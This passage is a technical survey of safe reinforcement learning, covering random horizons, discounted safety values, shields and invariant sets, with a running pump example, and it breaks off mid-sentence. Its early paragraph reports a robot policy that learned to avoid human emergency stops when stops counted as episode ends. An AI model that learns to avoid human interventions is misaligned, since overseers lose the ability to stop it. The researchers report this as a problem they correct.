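Bootstrapping at a truncated step is easy to get wrong in code. When a program stores episodes one after another, the entry after a truncated step belongs to the next episode, so its value should not be used. *rl-triton* (2026), a library for fast reward calculations, therefore requires a separate continuation value at each truncation. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) instead runs episodes past their nominal limit until the remaining discounted rewards can total no more than a chosen tolerance. With γ = 0.99, rewards of at most 1 and a tolerance of 1, this takes 459 extra steps.

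The opposite mistake can make an agent too cautious. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), a human expert can stop a robot in an emergency. When the researchers treated each stop as a true end of the episode, the policy learned to avoid stops above all else and its success rate collapsed, even though the reward in that test was always zero. They therefore treat stops as truncations.

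### Random horizons

A fixed horizon has a last moment that a policy can exploit. Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017), in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, remove it by making the horizon random. In their geometric LTL (GLTL), each temporal operator has a fixed probability of expiring at every step. Let γ be the probability that it continues, so that it expires with probability 1 − γ. (Littman and colleagues write μ, which means the probability of continuing in their worked example and of expiring in their tables.)

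- G_γ φ is true when φ holds at every step up to and including the one at which the operator expires.
- F_γ φ is true when φ holds at some step no later than the expiry.
- φ U_γ ψ is true when ψ holds at some step no later than the expiry, and φ holds at every step before it.

The operator checks 1/(1 − γ) steps on average, or 100 steps for γ = 0.99. If a run first becomes unsafe at step *n*, it satisfies G_γ *safe* with probability 1 − γⁿ, which is the probability that the operator expires during the *n* steps before the failure.

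At γ = 0.99, a policy that skips the service at step 0, after which the pump fails at step 11, satisfies the geometric rule with probability 1 − 0.99¹¹, or about 0.105. The policy that waits until step 90 to skip satisfies it with probability 0.64, and a policy that services the pump forever satisfies it with probability 1. If the operator is still active at step 90, skipping is no safer than it was at step 0, because the operator has the same chance of expiring within the next 11 steps.

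Because the expiry probability is constant, the learner's state also doesn't need a clock. In one example from Littman and colleagues, an agent on a 25-cell grid must reach a red cell without touching a blue one, and then reach a green cell. The combined model has only 98 states.

However, a random horizon is also ineffective when the failure comes long after the mistake. The table gives the probability that a pump satisfies the geometric rule if the controller skips at step 0.

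| States in the chain | Failure at step | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 0.105 | 0.011 |
| 100 | 101 | 0.64 | 0.096 |
| 1,000 | 1,001 | 0.99996 | 0.63 |
| 10,000 | 10,001 | above 0.99999 | 0.99995 |

The rule protects only against failures that follow within the order of 1/(1 − γ) steps. Even with 1,000 chain states, an exact optimiser with no other objective would service the pump, because servicing scores 1 and skipping scores 0.99996. But a learner with a tolerance of ε = 0.01 may choose either policy, and a small reward for skipping is enough to favour skipping.

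A probability threshold can bring back the clock-based exploit. Suppose the controller only has to satisfy the geometric rule with probability 0.99, measured from step 0. For the original pump with ten chain states, a skip at step 448 is then acceptable even though the pump is certain to fail, because the probability that the operator has expired before step 459 is just over 0.99.

GLTL can favour the route most likely to avoid bad states when no discounted penalty for those states would. In another example from Littman and colleagues, one route to a goal passes through a bad state for one step, while the other avoids bad states with probability 1 − *p* but otherwise leaves the agent stuck in one forever. Whenever *p* is below 1, the second route maximises the probability of reaching the goal without entering a bad state. With a discount factor of 0.8 and a reward of 1 at the goal, a penalty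 above 0.16 per step makes the second route optimal for *p* = 0.1. For *p* = 0.3 no penalty does, because a larger penalty also makes being stuck worse. The GLTL formula ¬*bad* U_γ *goal* counts only the first visit to a bad state, so it favours the second route in both cases.

The random horizon also makes the objective continuous in the transition probabilities. Suppose a system leaves its safe state with probability *p* at each step. Under "always safe", any positive *p* reduces its satisfaction probability from 1 to 0. It satisfies the geometric rule with probability

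(1 − γ) / (1 − γ + γ*p*),

which falls gradually as *p* grows. Littman and colleagues bound its sensitivity to errors in *p* by 1/(1 − γ)². In this example the steepest slope is in fact γ/(1 − γ), or 99 for γ = 0.99. This continuity makes the rule learnable, but it also means that small risks barely count. In the example with two greases, a controller that always uses the wrong grease, with a one-in-a-million chance of damage per service, satisfies the geometric rule with probability 0.99991. That is the same figure as for "safe up to step 100".

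### Discounted safety values

Instead of asking whether a run stays safe, engineers can ask how close it comes to failure. Let ℓ(*x*) be a safety signal that is positive when state *x* is unsafe and negative when it is safe. The safety value *V*(*x*) of a policy is the highest signal that a run from *x* ever reaches, so a positive value means that a failure will occur. If *x*′ is the next state, then

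*V*(*x*) = max{ ℓ(*x*), *V*(*x*′) }.

A learner cannot rely on this equation, because it has many solutions. For example, any constant at least as large as the highest signal satisfies it, so a learner that starts out expecting disaster everywhere would never correct itself. Fisac and colleagues solved this problem in 2019 with a discounted version:

*V*(*x*) = (1 − γ) ℓ(*x*) + γ max{ ℓ(*x*), *V*(*x*′) }.

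This is equivalent to ending the run with probability 1 − γ at each step and taking the worst signal up to that point. The equation has exactly one solution, which approaches the true safety value as γ approaches 1.

For the pump, let ℓ be −1 while the pump works and 1 after it fails. A state *n* steps before failure then has the discounted value 2γⁿ − 1. With γ = 0.99, this is positive for *n* up to 68 and negative after that. Every state in a chain of ten is therefore correctly classified as unsafe, but in a chain of 1,000, the first 932 are wrongly classified as safe.

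*λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates safety values over random stretches of a run. For each update, the method draws a number of steps *n* from a geometric distribution with mean 1/(1 − λ). The learning target is the higher of the worst signal observed in those *n* steps and the current value estimate at the state reached. The method includes that estimate only with probability δⁿ. Keeping δ below 1 again guarantees a unique solution.

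Chen and colleagues prove that this solution approaches the true safety value as λ approaches 1 and never exceeds it. When λ is below 1, the method can therefore make a doomed state look safe, but not the reverse. With λ = δ = 0.99, as in their main experiments, the exact solution for the pump marks the last 166 steps before failure as unsafe, compared with 68 for the discounted equation at γ = 0.99.

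The experiments used a Unitree G1 humanoid robot in simulation and in reality. For each task, the researchers trained a walking policy and then learned its safety value from runs in which the robot was pushed or otherwise disturbed. They labelled a state safe if no failure followed in the rest of the recorded run, assuming that a robot still safe at the end would remain so. The table shows how often each method marked a state as safe although a failure followed.

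| Method | Flat ground, simulated | Rough ground, simulated | Obstacles, simulated | Flat ground, real | Obstacles, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.99 | 0.21% | 6.49% | 6.12% | 20.31% | 30.54% |
| λ = 0.5 | 31.91% | 45.45% | 48.02% | 18.77% | 48.35% |
| Discounted, one step at a time | 49.31% | 59.68% | 60.47% | 45.21% | 72.20% |
| Trained directly on the labels | 0.09% | 2.71% | 2.05% | 19.92% | 23.21% |

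Much of the improvement over the discounted method probably comes from faster learning. The discounted method passes information about a failure back one step per update, and training lasted only 2,000 updates. With λ = 0, the new method also looks one step ahead, and it did about as badly as the discounted method in simulation.

On flat ground, the real robot got slightly fewer false "safe" verdicts with λ = 0.5, which looks ahead 2 steps on average, than with λ = 0.99, which looks ahead 100. Chen and colleagues suggest that noisy body sensors made distant predictions unreliable. They recommend matching the average look-ahead to the usual time to failure, which works only if the designer knows that time.

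The method evaluates an existing policy and does not produce a controller. Chen and colleagues do not claim that the trained network guarantees safety. They point out that real runs are finite, which biases both the labels and the learned values.

### Survival as a constraint

*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, 2026) uses a random horizon to train controllers. At each step, the agent receives a violation signal *c* ≥ 0 and "survives" with probability α = exp(−*kc*), where *k* sets the strictness, so it always survives a step without a violation. Once it fails to survive, the agent earns no more credit, although the simulation may continue. In the learning update, the reward *r* becomes α*r* and the discount factor γ becomes αγ.

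The objective is the expected reward at a random time drawn from a geometric distribution, counted only if the agent has survived until then. The agent must survive to that time with probability at least ρ. A learner can enforce this constraint by adding a constant bonus to the reward, since only a surviving agent collects it.

If the violation in the pump's failure state is so large that α is practically 0 there, skipping at step 0 gives a survival probability of 0.105 at γ = 0.99, the same as under the geometric rule. With 1,000 states in the chain, the survival probability is 0.99996. If ρ is 0.99, the optimal policy for the 1,000-state pump is to skip immediately, because this satisfies the constraint and collects the rewards as early as possible.

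Milosevic and colleagues tested the method on simulated human bodies with 18, 22 and 90 muscles. The violation signals measured departures from a target walking speed and excessive ground forces, joint torques and muscle use. The researchers compared the method with an existing one for natural walking that adjusts the weight on effort during training. Over three training runs per model, they measured the share of the gait cycle that fell within one standard deviation of human data. The two methods' best results were close, at 75.9% against 75.8% for the smallest model and 62.9% against 64.6% for the largest. On the largest model, the new method reached its best result after 21 million training steps, and the older one after 90 million.

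These signals suit the method because they appear while the gait is getting worse. The pump's chain has no such signal, so every step in it counts as fully survived.

Milosevic and colleagues also tested the method on eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a benchmark that limits the total penalty for violations over an episode. The method greatly reduced violations compared with unconstrained training, but it did not always meet the limit. In a task where a simulated car has to press buttons, one version of the method either exceeded the limit or lost most of its reward, depending on the setting. They also prove that the survival probability can stay the same while the total penalty grows without bound. They state that the method gives no hard safety guarantee for individual actions or states, and advise combining it with shielding or similar techniques where such a guarantee is needed.

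### As γ approaches 1

For any fixed policy, the probability of satisfying the geometric rule approaches the probability of satisfying "always safe" as γ approaches 1. This is because a run that fails at step *n* scores 1 − γⁿ, which tends to 0, while a run that never fails scores 1 for every γ. The discounted substitutes for LTL mentioned earlier depend on the same kind of limit. One of them, published by Bozkurt and colleagues in 2020, uses an automaton to track the formula. Each visit to an accepting state earns a reward of 1 − γ and discounts later rewards by γ. For "always safe", the rewards up to a failure at step *n* again add up to 1 − γⁿ. Yang and colleagues call such limits "unreachable", because a learner must always use some γ below 1.

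In a finite MDP, some γ below 1 is enough to find the best policy for "always safe", but the γ needed depends on the environment. Suppose the pump's controller can choose an overhaul at step 0 instead of a skip. After an overhaul, the pump has a 1% chance of failing at step 1 and otherwise runs safely forever. The overhaul is better under "always safe" because it satisfies the property with probability 0.99, while the skip satisfies it with probability 0.

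Under the geometric rule, the overhaul scores 1 − 0.01γ. With *L* states in the chain, skipping scores 1 − γᴸ⁺¹, so the overhaul is better only if γᴸ > 0.01. The threshold for γ is about 0.631 when *L* = 10, 0.9954 when *L* = 1,000, and 0.9999954 when *L* = 1,000,000. A learner that has never seen the end of the chain doesn't know which threshold applies. At γ = 0.99 and *L* = 1,000, it would skip even if it knew every transition probability exactly.

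Even when γ ranks the policies correctly, the difference between their scores may be too small. With the two greases, the right one scores higher at every γ, but at γ = 0.99 and a damage probability of one in a million, the scores differ by only 0.00009. A difference of 0.01 requires a γ of about 0.9999, or about 0.9999999 if the damage is a thousand times rarer.

Raising γ also makes learning take longer. Yang and colleagues show how many steps of a run are enough to determine its GLTL score to within ε. For a single operator with ε = 0.01, the number is 459 when γ = 0.99 and about 46,000 when γ = 0.9999. Their bound grows quickly with the number of operators, because the proof relies on all of them expiring at the same step. For the response rule "every request eventually gets a grant", with γ = 0.99 for both operators, the bound is also about 46,000.

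Some methods raise γ gradually during training, but they still have to stop at a final value. The discounted baseline in Chen and colleagues' comparison raised γ from 0.9 to 0.99. To know that the final value is high enough, a designer needs limits on how long failures can take to appear and how rare the decisive transitions can be.

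## Re-checking a finite window at every step

A fixed horizon has a last step that counts, and a policy can arrange for the failure to come just after it. Shields and many industrial controllers avoid this by moving the horizon along with the system. (A shield is a component that blocks or replaces an agent's action when a safety check fails.) In its simplest form, the shield repeats the following loop:

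1. Take the action that the agent proposes in the current state.
2. Look for a sequence of *H* actions that begins with it and keeps the next *H* states safe.
3. If there is one, let the action through. If not, replace it with an action that does begin such a sequence.
4. Carry out this one action and start again from the new state.

With *H* = 11, the shield never lets the pump's controller skip a service. The pump would fail 11 steps after a skip, at the last step of the window. Because the window always extends 11 steps from the present, it includes that failure no matter when the controller tries to skip.

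With *H* = 10, the shield lets the controller skip at any time, because the next ten states are all safe. One step later, the pump is in *d*1 and the window includes the failure, so every action fails the check. The shield detects the failure ten steps in advance, but to prevent it, the shield had to block the skip one step earlier.

### How long the window has to be

Suppose the system has no randomness and the shield has a correct model of it. Let *m* be the largest number of steps for which any policy can delay failure after the system first moves from a non-doomed state to a doomed one. The check works if *H* is at least *m* + 1. For the pump, *m* is 10, because the pump enters the chain at *d*1 and fails ten steps later.

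This is enough if the agent starts in a state that is not doomed. At least one endless safe run begins there, and its first action passes the check for every *H*, so the shield can always allow at least one action. An action that leads into a doomed state cannot pass, because failure follows within *m* + 1 steps whatever the agent does next. Every action that passes therefore leads to another state that is not doomed, where the same argument applies.

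In a random system, an action may raise the probability of failure without making it certain. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) therefore assumes there is a horizon *H*\* long enough that if the probability of ever failing after an action reaches the permitted limit, the probability of failing within *H*\* steps also reaches it. Its examples are a car too close to an obstacle to stop, which will hit it within a bounded time, and a submarine that fails to surface, which will run out of oxygen.

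*H*\* is hard to choose. RECREG's suggested rule of thumb is the greatest distance from the initial state to the violation state in the safety rule's automaton. For "always safe" this distance is 1, but the pump needs a window of 11 because the delay comes from the pump and the automaton tracks only the labels. Goodall and Belardinelli also suggest increasing *H*\* until the system is as safe as required. But if the pump's chain had 1,000 states and each test lasted 100 steps, even a window of one step would appear long enough.

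### Shields that look ahead

The original form of shielding computes the safe actions for every state in advance, using a model that an engineer has to supply. This analysis covers an unlimited number of future steps, but building the model and analysing every state can be impractical. Checking only a few steps ahead from the current state takes less work.

Bounded prescience shielding, which Giacobbe and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses an Atari game's program as its model and runs it forward to search for a safe path. In the worst case it has to try every path. Goodall and Belardinelli (2023) point out in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that this takes a lot of computation even for a window of five steps. With four actions to choose from at each step, five steps give 1,024 paths.

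He, León and Belardinelli (2021), in *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?*, replaced the program with a model the agent learns from experience. Their method, latent shielding, simulates a few runs in which the agent takes the proposed action and then follows its policy with added noise. If too many of these runs become unsafe, the shield tries other actions. If it finds no safe one, the agent acts at random.

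They tested it on two tasks. In the first, the agent moved around a grid and had to avoid red squares. In the second, it drove a car as close as possible to the edge of a cliff, with controls that sometimes repeated the previous action. The shield looked 2 steps ahead on the grid and 6 steps ahead at the cliff. (Goodall and Belardinelli later gave the method's window as 15 steps, but in these experiments 15 was the length of the imagined runs used for training.) The table shows the average number of violations per test episode, over five training runs.

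| Task | No shield | Latent shield | Bounded prescience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, same map every time | 2.25 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Grid, new map every episode | 33.7 | 4.50 | 0 |
| Cliff, controls stick 10% of the time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cliff, controls stick 50% of the time | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.22 |

In the grid, a very short window can be enough. The agent can always stand still, so no square makes a violation unavoidable, and a shield with a correct model needs to check only the next move. The latent shield's remaining violations there come from errors in its learned model or from the small number of runs it samples. At the cliff, sticking controls can carry a car over the edge even if the driver brakes in time, so neither shield prevented every fall. The difference between 0.18 and 0.22 is far smaller than the variation between episodes.

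Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020), in *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, assumed they knew how the other agents behave, including the probabilities of their choices, rather than learning a model. They tested their shield on a two-player version of the game Snake. A snake chooses a direction only at crossings, so while the snake is in a corridor, the shield can calculate the collision risk of each option at the next crossing. With a window of 15 steps, the learning agent never lost through a collision. After training, it won about 96% of its games, compared with about 54% for an agent without a shield.

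This shield compares each option's risk with the lowest risk available, rather than with a fixed limit. It blocks any option whose risk is higher by more than a chosen factor. If the factor is 2 and the safest corridor has a 10% risk, the snake may enter any corridor with a risk of up to 20%. The snake always has at least one option, but the shield also lets it proceed when every option is dangerous.

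The computing time grew exponentially with the length of the window. Every calculation took less than a second for windows of up to 17 steps. The slowest took about three seconds at 20 steps and minutes near 30. For comparison, Könighofer and colleagues cite an earlier shield for a similar task that was computed for all states in advance. It took about six hours with a window of 10 steps.

### A learned estimate at the end of the window

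A shield can also cover a longer window without simulating more steps, by using a learned estimate of what happens afterward. Goodall and Belardinelli's approximate model-based shielding simulates runs of 15 steps and adds the estimate of a "safety critic", a neural network trained to predict the discounted cost of future violations. The critic is meant to extend the window to 30 steps. The shield simulates 512 runs and accepts the proposed action if at least 99% of them count as safe. Otherwise, a separate policy trained only to avoid violations chooses the action.

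They trained one agent per method on each of five Atari games for 10 million steps and counted all violations during training. The method in the middle column of the table adds a violation penalty to the reward.

| Game | No shield | Penalty | Look-ahead shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 | 16,802 | 12,638 |
| Double Dunk | 877,499 | 359,018 | 66,248 |
| Enduro | 167,933 | 174,217 | 132,147 |
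| Kung-Fu Master | 427,476 | 567,559 | 10,936 |
| Seaquest | 73,641 | 64,679 | 40,147 |

The reductions relative to no shield range from 21% in Enduro to 97% in Kung-Fu Master. On Enduro, two older learning algorithms without a shield had even fewer violations (108,000 and 129,012). Each count comes from a single training run, so some of these differences could be due to chance. The counts also include early training, when neither the model nor the critic had learned much.

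A critic can help with the pump. If the shield simulates only five steps, a skip looks safe because the simulated run ends in *d*5. If earlier runs have ended in failure, the critic may have learned that *d*5 leads to a breakdown six steps later, and the shield can then block the skip. This protection depends on the accuracy of the critic's prediction for *d*5. As with bootstrapping at a time limit, the critic has no failures to learn from if no training run has reached the end of the chain.

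Goodall and Belardinelli prove that their test is correct for the simulated steps if the model is correct. For later steps, they assume that the critic accurately predicts the expected discounted cost. Even an accurate critic isn't quite enough in a random system, because a likely violation soon can have the same expected discounted cost as a certain one much later. Suppose a violation costs 1 and the discount factor is 0.99. A run counts as safe for 30 steps if its cost is below 0.99²⁹, or about 0.75, because a certain violation within 30 steps would cost at least that much. Now suppose a run ends its 15 simulated steps in a state where the next step causes a violation with probability 0.7 and the system is otherwise safe forever. A perfect critic gives this state a value of 0.7, so the run counts as safe.

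### Small risks in many windows

A shield for a random system usually has to allow some risk in each window, and that risk accumulates. If the probability of failure is 1% in each of 100 successive windows, given that the system has survived so far, the probability of surviving all of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Surviving 100 windows with probability 99% requires a risk of only about 0.01% per window. As with the delivery robot's repeated episodes, any constant risk above zero reduces the probability of surviving an endless run to zero.

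Könighofer and colleagues chose a finite window partly because the probability of a violation over an endless run is often 1 whatever the agent does. In those cases, an unbounded check could not distinguish a careful action from a reckless one. A finite window can still be used to rank the actions, but the ranking does not limit the total risk.

RECREG limits the total by giving each step a risk budget. The agent has a task policy, which pursues the reward, and a backup policy, which tries only to stay safe. At step *t*, the shield considers what would happen if the agent took the proposed action and the backup policy then controlled the system forever. It accepts the action if the probability of failure in that case is below ε*ₜ*. The budgets ε₀, ε₁, ε₂ and so on have a finite sum of at most ε. One possible choice is

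ε*ₜ* = 6ε / (π²(*t* + 1)²).

For ε = 0.05, this allows a risk of about 0.03 at step 0 and about 0.000003 at step 99.

To see how the budgets limit the total, let *Rₜ* be the probability that the system would fail if the backup policy took over at step *t* and kept control. After a failure, *R* is 1. If the backup policy acts at step *t*, the expected value of *R* at the next step equals *Rₜ*. If the shield accepts a task action instead, the expected value at the next step is below ε*ₜ*. In both cases it is at most *Rₜ* + ε*ₜ*. The probability of failure by any step is at most the expected value of *R* at that step, so the probability of ever failing is at most

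*R*₀ + ε₀ + ε₁ + ε₂ + …

Goodall and Belardinelli state a stronger result. They require *R*₀ to be below ε and conclude that the total risk is at most ε. However, their proof leaves out the risk from the backup policy's actions before the task policy first acts. Suppose ε is 0.1, the budgets are 0.05 at steps 0 and 1, and no later task actions are allowed. At step 0, every action causes failure with probability 0.09, which exceeds the budget, so the backup policy acts. If the system survives, the backup policy could keep it safe forever, but the shield also allows a task action with a risk of 0.049. The total risk is then 1 − 0.91 × 0.951, or about 0.135. The designer can correct this by requiring the sum of *R*₀ and the budgets to be at most ε. The problem does not arise for the pump, because a backup policy that always services it has no risk.

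In the published tests, RECREG mostly met its required safety rates. When the shield was given all the transition probabilities, the measured safety rates in three small environments were 1.000, 0.997 and 0.997, against requirements of 0.95, 0.99 and 0.99. In a fourth, the rate was 0.951, below the required 0.96 but within the margin of error. These tests used finite episodes, for which the designer can simply divide ε by the number of steps.

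Endless runs are much harder if the shield has to learn the probabilities. For each state and action, RECREG's theorem requires a number of observations of the order of

(*H*\*/ε′)² · |S| · log(|A||S|/δ),

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, δ is the permitted chance of an error in the check, and ε′ must be smaller than the current budget. With *H*\* = 11 and the budget for step 99 above, the first factor alone is about 13 trillion. It grows with the fourth power of the step number, so any fixed amount of data supports the guarantee for only a limited number of steps. This fits the result that "always safe" is not PAC-learnable. Knowing *H*\* allows the shield to use a finite window, but it does not tell the shield how rare a dangerous transition can be.

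### Requiring the plan to end in an invariant set

In model predictive control, a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first action, and plans again. As with a look-ahead shield, a plan can be safe through its last step but leave the system with no safe way to continue. The standard solution is to require each plan to end in an invariant set, a set of safe states that some policy can keep the system inside forever.

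Let *K* be such a set. For every state *x* in *K*, there is an action κ(*x*) that leads to another state in *K*. The shield accepts an action only if it begins a plan of *H* actions that passes only through safe states and ends in *K*. If the model is correct and there is no randomness, then one acceptable plan at the start is enough to keep the system safe forever:

1. Suppose that the current plan consists of the actions *a*₀, *a*₁, …, *a*_{H−1}, and that it leads from the current state *x*₀ through the safe states *x*₁, *x*₂, … to *x*_H in *K*.
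2. The controller carries out *a*₀. The system is now in *x*₁, which is safe.
3. The remaining actions *a*₁, …, *a*_{H−1} still lead from *x*₁ through safe states to *x*_H. This is a plan of *H* − 1 actions.
4. Append the action κ(*x*_H). It leads to a state that is also in *K*, and therefore safe.
5. The result is again a plan of *H* actions that passes through safe states and ends in *K*, so the shield has at least one acceptable action in *x*₁.

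The same steps apply after every later action. If the controller can find an acceptable plan now, it can also find one at the next step, a property engineers call recursive feasibility. The controller can switch to a more rewarding plan at each step, and the shifted plan remains available if it finds nothing better.

For the pump, let *K* contain only *s*, with servicing as the action that keeps the pump there. A plan that begins with a skip leads into the chain and then to failure, never back to *s*, so the shield blocks skipping for every *H*. If the chain had a million states, the simple look-ahead would need a window of 1,000,001 steps, but the shield with *K* would still need only one.

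A simple look-ahead never blocks an action that could begin an endless safe run, but it may accept one that leads to a doomed state. A check with an invariant set never accepts such an action, but it may block safe ones. A longer window can reduce the errors of either check and never adds to them.

To see the effect of the second error, suppose the controller can also repair the pump in any of the states *d*1 to *d*5, and a repair returns it to *s*. Skipping a service is now safe as long as a repair follows in time. But with *K* = {*s*} and *H* = 1, the shield still blocks the skip, because the pump would be in *d*1 at the end of the plan. With *H* = 2, it accepts the plan "skip, then repair". After the skip, it also lets the pump run to *d*5, since a repair is always available at the next step. At *d*5 it requires a repair, because no plan leads from *d*6 back to *s*.

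The controller can therefore earn a reward of 5 every six steps and remain safe forever. It could do the same with *H* = 1 and the larger invariant set {*s*, *d*1, …, *d*5}, so the designer can trade window length against set size. In this example, the simple look-ahead would need *H* = 6 to stop the pump from moving from *d*5 to *d*6.

### Where the set and the backup policy come from

Sometimes an invariant set is obvious. A parked car can stay parked, and a landed drone can stay on the ground. Larger sets let the agent do more, but they are hard to compute in systems with many variables. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) starts from a small set and enlarges it with a learned backup policy.

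The small set, or base set, surrounds a state in which the system can remain. Yun and colleagues prove that a simple controller keeps the system inside this set, then train the backup policy to bring the system there from elsewhere. The reward is β*ᴺ* if the system arrives safely after *N* steps and 0 if it fails or never arrives. Because β is between 0 and 1, the policy learns to arrive quickly as well as safely.

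The enlarged set contains every state from which the backup policy safely reaches the base set within a time *T*. It is also invariant, by much the same argument as above. If the backup policy takes over, the system stays safe for the rest of the route and reaches the base set within *T*, and the base controller then keeps it there.

The shield does not have to store this set, because it can test a state by simulating the backup policy from it. The backup policy does not have to be proven good either, because the shield excludes any state from which the simulated policy fails to reach the base set. A mistake in the backup policy therefore makes the shield more restrictive, whereas a mistake in a safety critic can make it accept a doomed state.

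After training the backup policy, Yun and colleagues train a task policy with a correction step that replaces each proposed action with the nearest one that keeps a safe return to the base set available. Because the correction is part of the training, the task policy can learn to perform well under it.

In one test, a vehicle had to follow a winding path that sometimes left the permitted lane. In the other, a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables had to fly a vertical loop whose top was half a metre above a height limit. Following either path exactly would have broken the rules. The researchers trained each method ten times and tested each result in 1,000 episodes. The table gives the share of safe episodes and the typical distance from the path.

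| Method | Vehicle: safe episodes | Vehicle: sideways error | Quadrotor: safe episodes | Quadrotor: position error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned backup policy | 100% | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m |
| Hand-designed backup policy | 100% | 0.97 m | 100% | 1.34 m |
| Model predictive shielding | 97.8% | 0.68 m | 100% | 1.99 m |
| Explicit safety function | 100% | 1.75 m | 100% | 3.71 m |
| High penalty for violations | 100% | 1.11 m | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
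| Low penalty for violations | 1.8% | 0.53 m | 47.3% | 1.00 m |

The first two methods differ only in the backup policy, so comparing them shows how much a small invariant set limits performance. With the hand-designed policy, the quadrotor could recover from 60% of the relevant states, but from only 35.5% of those near the height limit. With the learned policy, these figures rose to 84% and 69.3%, and the tracking error fell by more than half. In a separate test with a longer *T*, the vehicle's set covered 98% of the examined part of the largest possible invariant set.

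The high-penalty method also stayed safe in all 10,000 vehicle episodes, but each episode lasted only 20 seconds and nothing guarantees its later behaviour. The learned backup policy provides a guarantee with no time limit, which applies to any task policy, even an untrained one, as long as the correction step remains in place. When Yun and colleagues removed this step from the trained quadrotor controller, no episode was safe. Every episode was safe when they added it only after training, but the tracking error was 41–45% higher.

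The method is also fast enough for real-time control, taking less than a millisecond to choose an action on a graphics processor. The number of conditions the correction step must satisfy grows in proportion to the length of the look-ahead. The method avoids the exponential growth seen in Snake because the shield simulates one backup policy instead of considering every possible sequence of choices.

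### Endless tasks from finite pieces

Some systems have to keep repeating a task and cannot wait in a safe place. Wang and Zhu's *Deductive Synthesis of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Infinite Horizon Tasks* gives the example of a car that must drive back and forth between positions A and B forever. A direct proof for a long run is difficult because the proof tools compute a region containing all possible future states, and the approximation errors in this region grow with every step.

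Wang and Zhu instead divide the task into short parts, each with a starting region and a target region. For the car, one part is the drive from A to B and the other is the drive back. The regions also limit the car's speed, since a car that arrives too fast may be unable to turn around. For each part, they train a policy and then prove that, from every state in the starting region, it brings the car to the target region within a fixed number of steps without breaking the safety rule.

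The parts must also fit together. Every state in which the car can arrive at B must lie in the starting region for the drive back, and every state in which it can return to A must lie in the starting region for the next drive to B. If both conditions hold, the car can repeat the cycle forever, so two finite proofs cover an endless run. For more complicated tasks, the method represents the parts as a graph and searches for a route that leads into a cycle.

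The same principle applies to the controller that skips a service, lets the pump run to *d*5 and then repairs it. An engineer only has to check the six steps of one cycle to guarantee safety indefinitely, because the cycle ends in the state where it began. Six safe steps that ended in *d*6 would show nothing about any later cycle.

### When the model is wrong

The proof of recursive feasibility assumes that taking action *a*₀ brings the system to the predicted state *x*₁. If the system ends up elsewhere, the rest of the plan may no longer be safe. When prediction errors have a known bound, the designer can require the plan to work for every error within it. Wang and Zhu do this by allowing a bounded disturbance at every step of their proofs. A larger bound covers more errors but makes the conditions harder to satisfy, so the agent can do less.

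A learned model's errors also build up over the window. If the predicted probabilities are off by at most α at each step, the predicted risk over *H* steps can be off by as much as *H*α. A longer window covers more distant failures but therefore requires a more accurate model. For approximate model-based shielding with a window of 30 steps and a tolerance of 0.09, the theoretical guarantee requires an error of at most 0.003 per step in every state. Even then, the guaranteed probability that the 512 imagined runs give an estimate within the tolerance is only about 75%, compared with 99.95% for a perfect model.

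A poor model can also make a shield too strict. If an untrained model marks every state as unsafe, the shield stops the agent from exploring, so the model never gets the data it needs to improve. He and colleagues therefore left their shield off at the start of training and switched it on gradually or after a set number of episodes. On the grid, these agents earned more reward over the first 100 episodes than agents shielded from the start, but they had no protection in the early episodes.

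An invariant set also depends on the model, because invariance is a claim about everything that can happen after the window. If grease A damages the pump once in a million services but the model omits this damage, the set {*s*} is not invariant, yet the shield accepts every service.

Samples alone cannot rule out such rare damage, so the designer needs another reason to believe the set is invariant, such as knowledge of how the grease and pump work. With that knowledge, a one-step window is enough to keep the pump safe forever.

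## How deep a bounded check must go when the model is known

If the designer has a finite model that lists every possible transition, a computer can find the largest invariant set, and with it the shortest look-ahead window that never lets the system enter a doomed state. The calculation uses only which transitions are possible, not their probabilities.

### Working backwards from failure

Let *W*₀ be the set of all safe states, and let *W*ᵢ₊₁ be the set of safe states with at least one action whose possible successors all lie in *W*ᵢ. Then *W*ᵢ contains exactly the states from which a controller can guarantee safety for *i* more steps.

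For the pump, the sets shrink by one state per round until only *s* is left:

| Set | States | Removed in this round |
|---|---|---|
| *W*₀ | *s*, *d*1 to *d*10 | |
| *W*₁ | *s*, *d*1 to *d*9 | *d*10, which leads to *f* |
| *W*₂ | *s*, *d*1 to *d*8 | *d*9, which leads to *d*10 |
| … | … | … |
| *W*₁₀ | *s* | *d*1, which leads to *d*2 |
| *W*₁₁ | *s* | none |

Rounds can remove states but never add them, because a controller that can stay safe for *i* + 1 steps can also stay safe for *i* steps. Once a round removes no states, no later round will remove any, since each set depends only on the one before. In a model with *n* states, the sets therefore stop changing within *n* rounds.

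The final set is invariant, because each of its states has an action that keeps the system inside it. From any state outside the set, every policy has some chance of failing within a known number of steps. So a finite calculation determines from which states a controller can satisfy "always safe" with probability 1.

The sets also give the window that a look-ahead shield needs. In a system without randomness, a shield with window *H* accepts an action if it leads to a state in *W*_{H−1}. The pump's sets stop changing at *W*₁₀, which gives the 11-step window found earlier. If the controller can repair the pump in *d*1 to *d*5, they stop changing at *W*₅, which gives the 6-step window.

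The difficulty is the number of states. A system with 100 on/off variables can have about 10³⁰. Verification tools use compact descriptions of whole sets of states instead of listing each one, but these descriptions can also become too large to store.

### Searching for one failing run

Biere, Cimatti and colleagues (1999), in *Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs*, introduced bounded model checking, which looks for a single failing run and doesn't store sets of states. It checks a system whose controller is already fixed. The tool makes one copy of the system's variables for each step from 0 to *k* and joins them in a logical formula:

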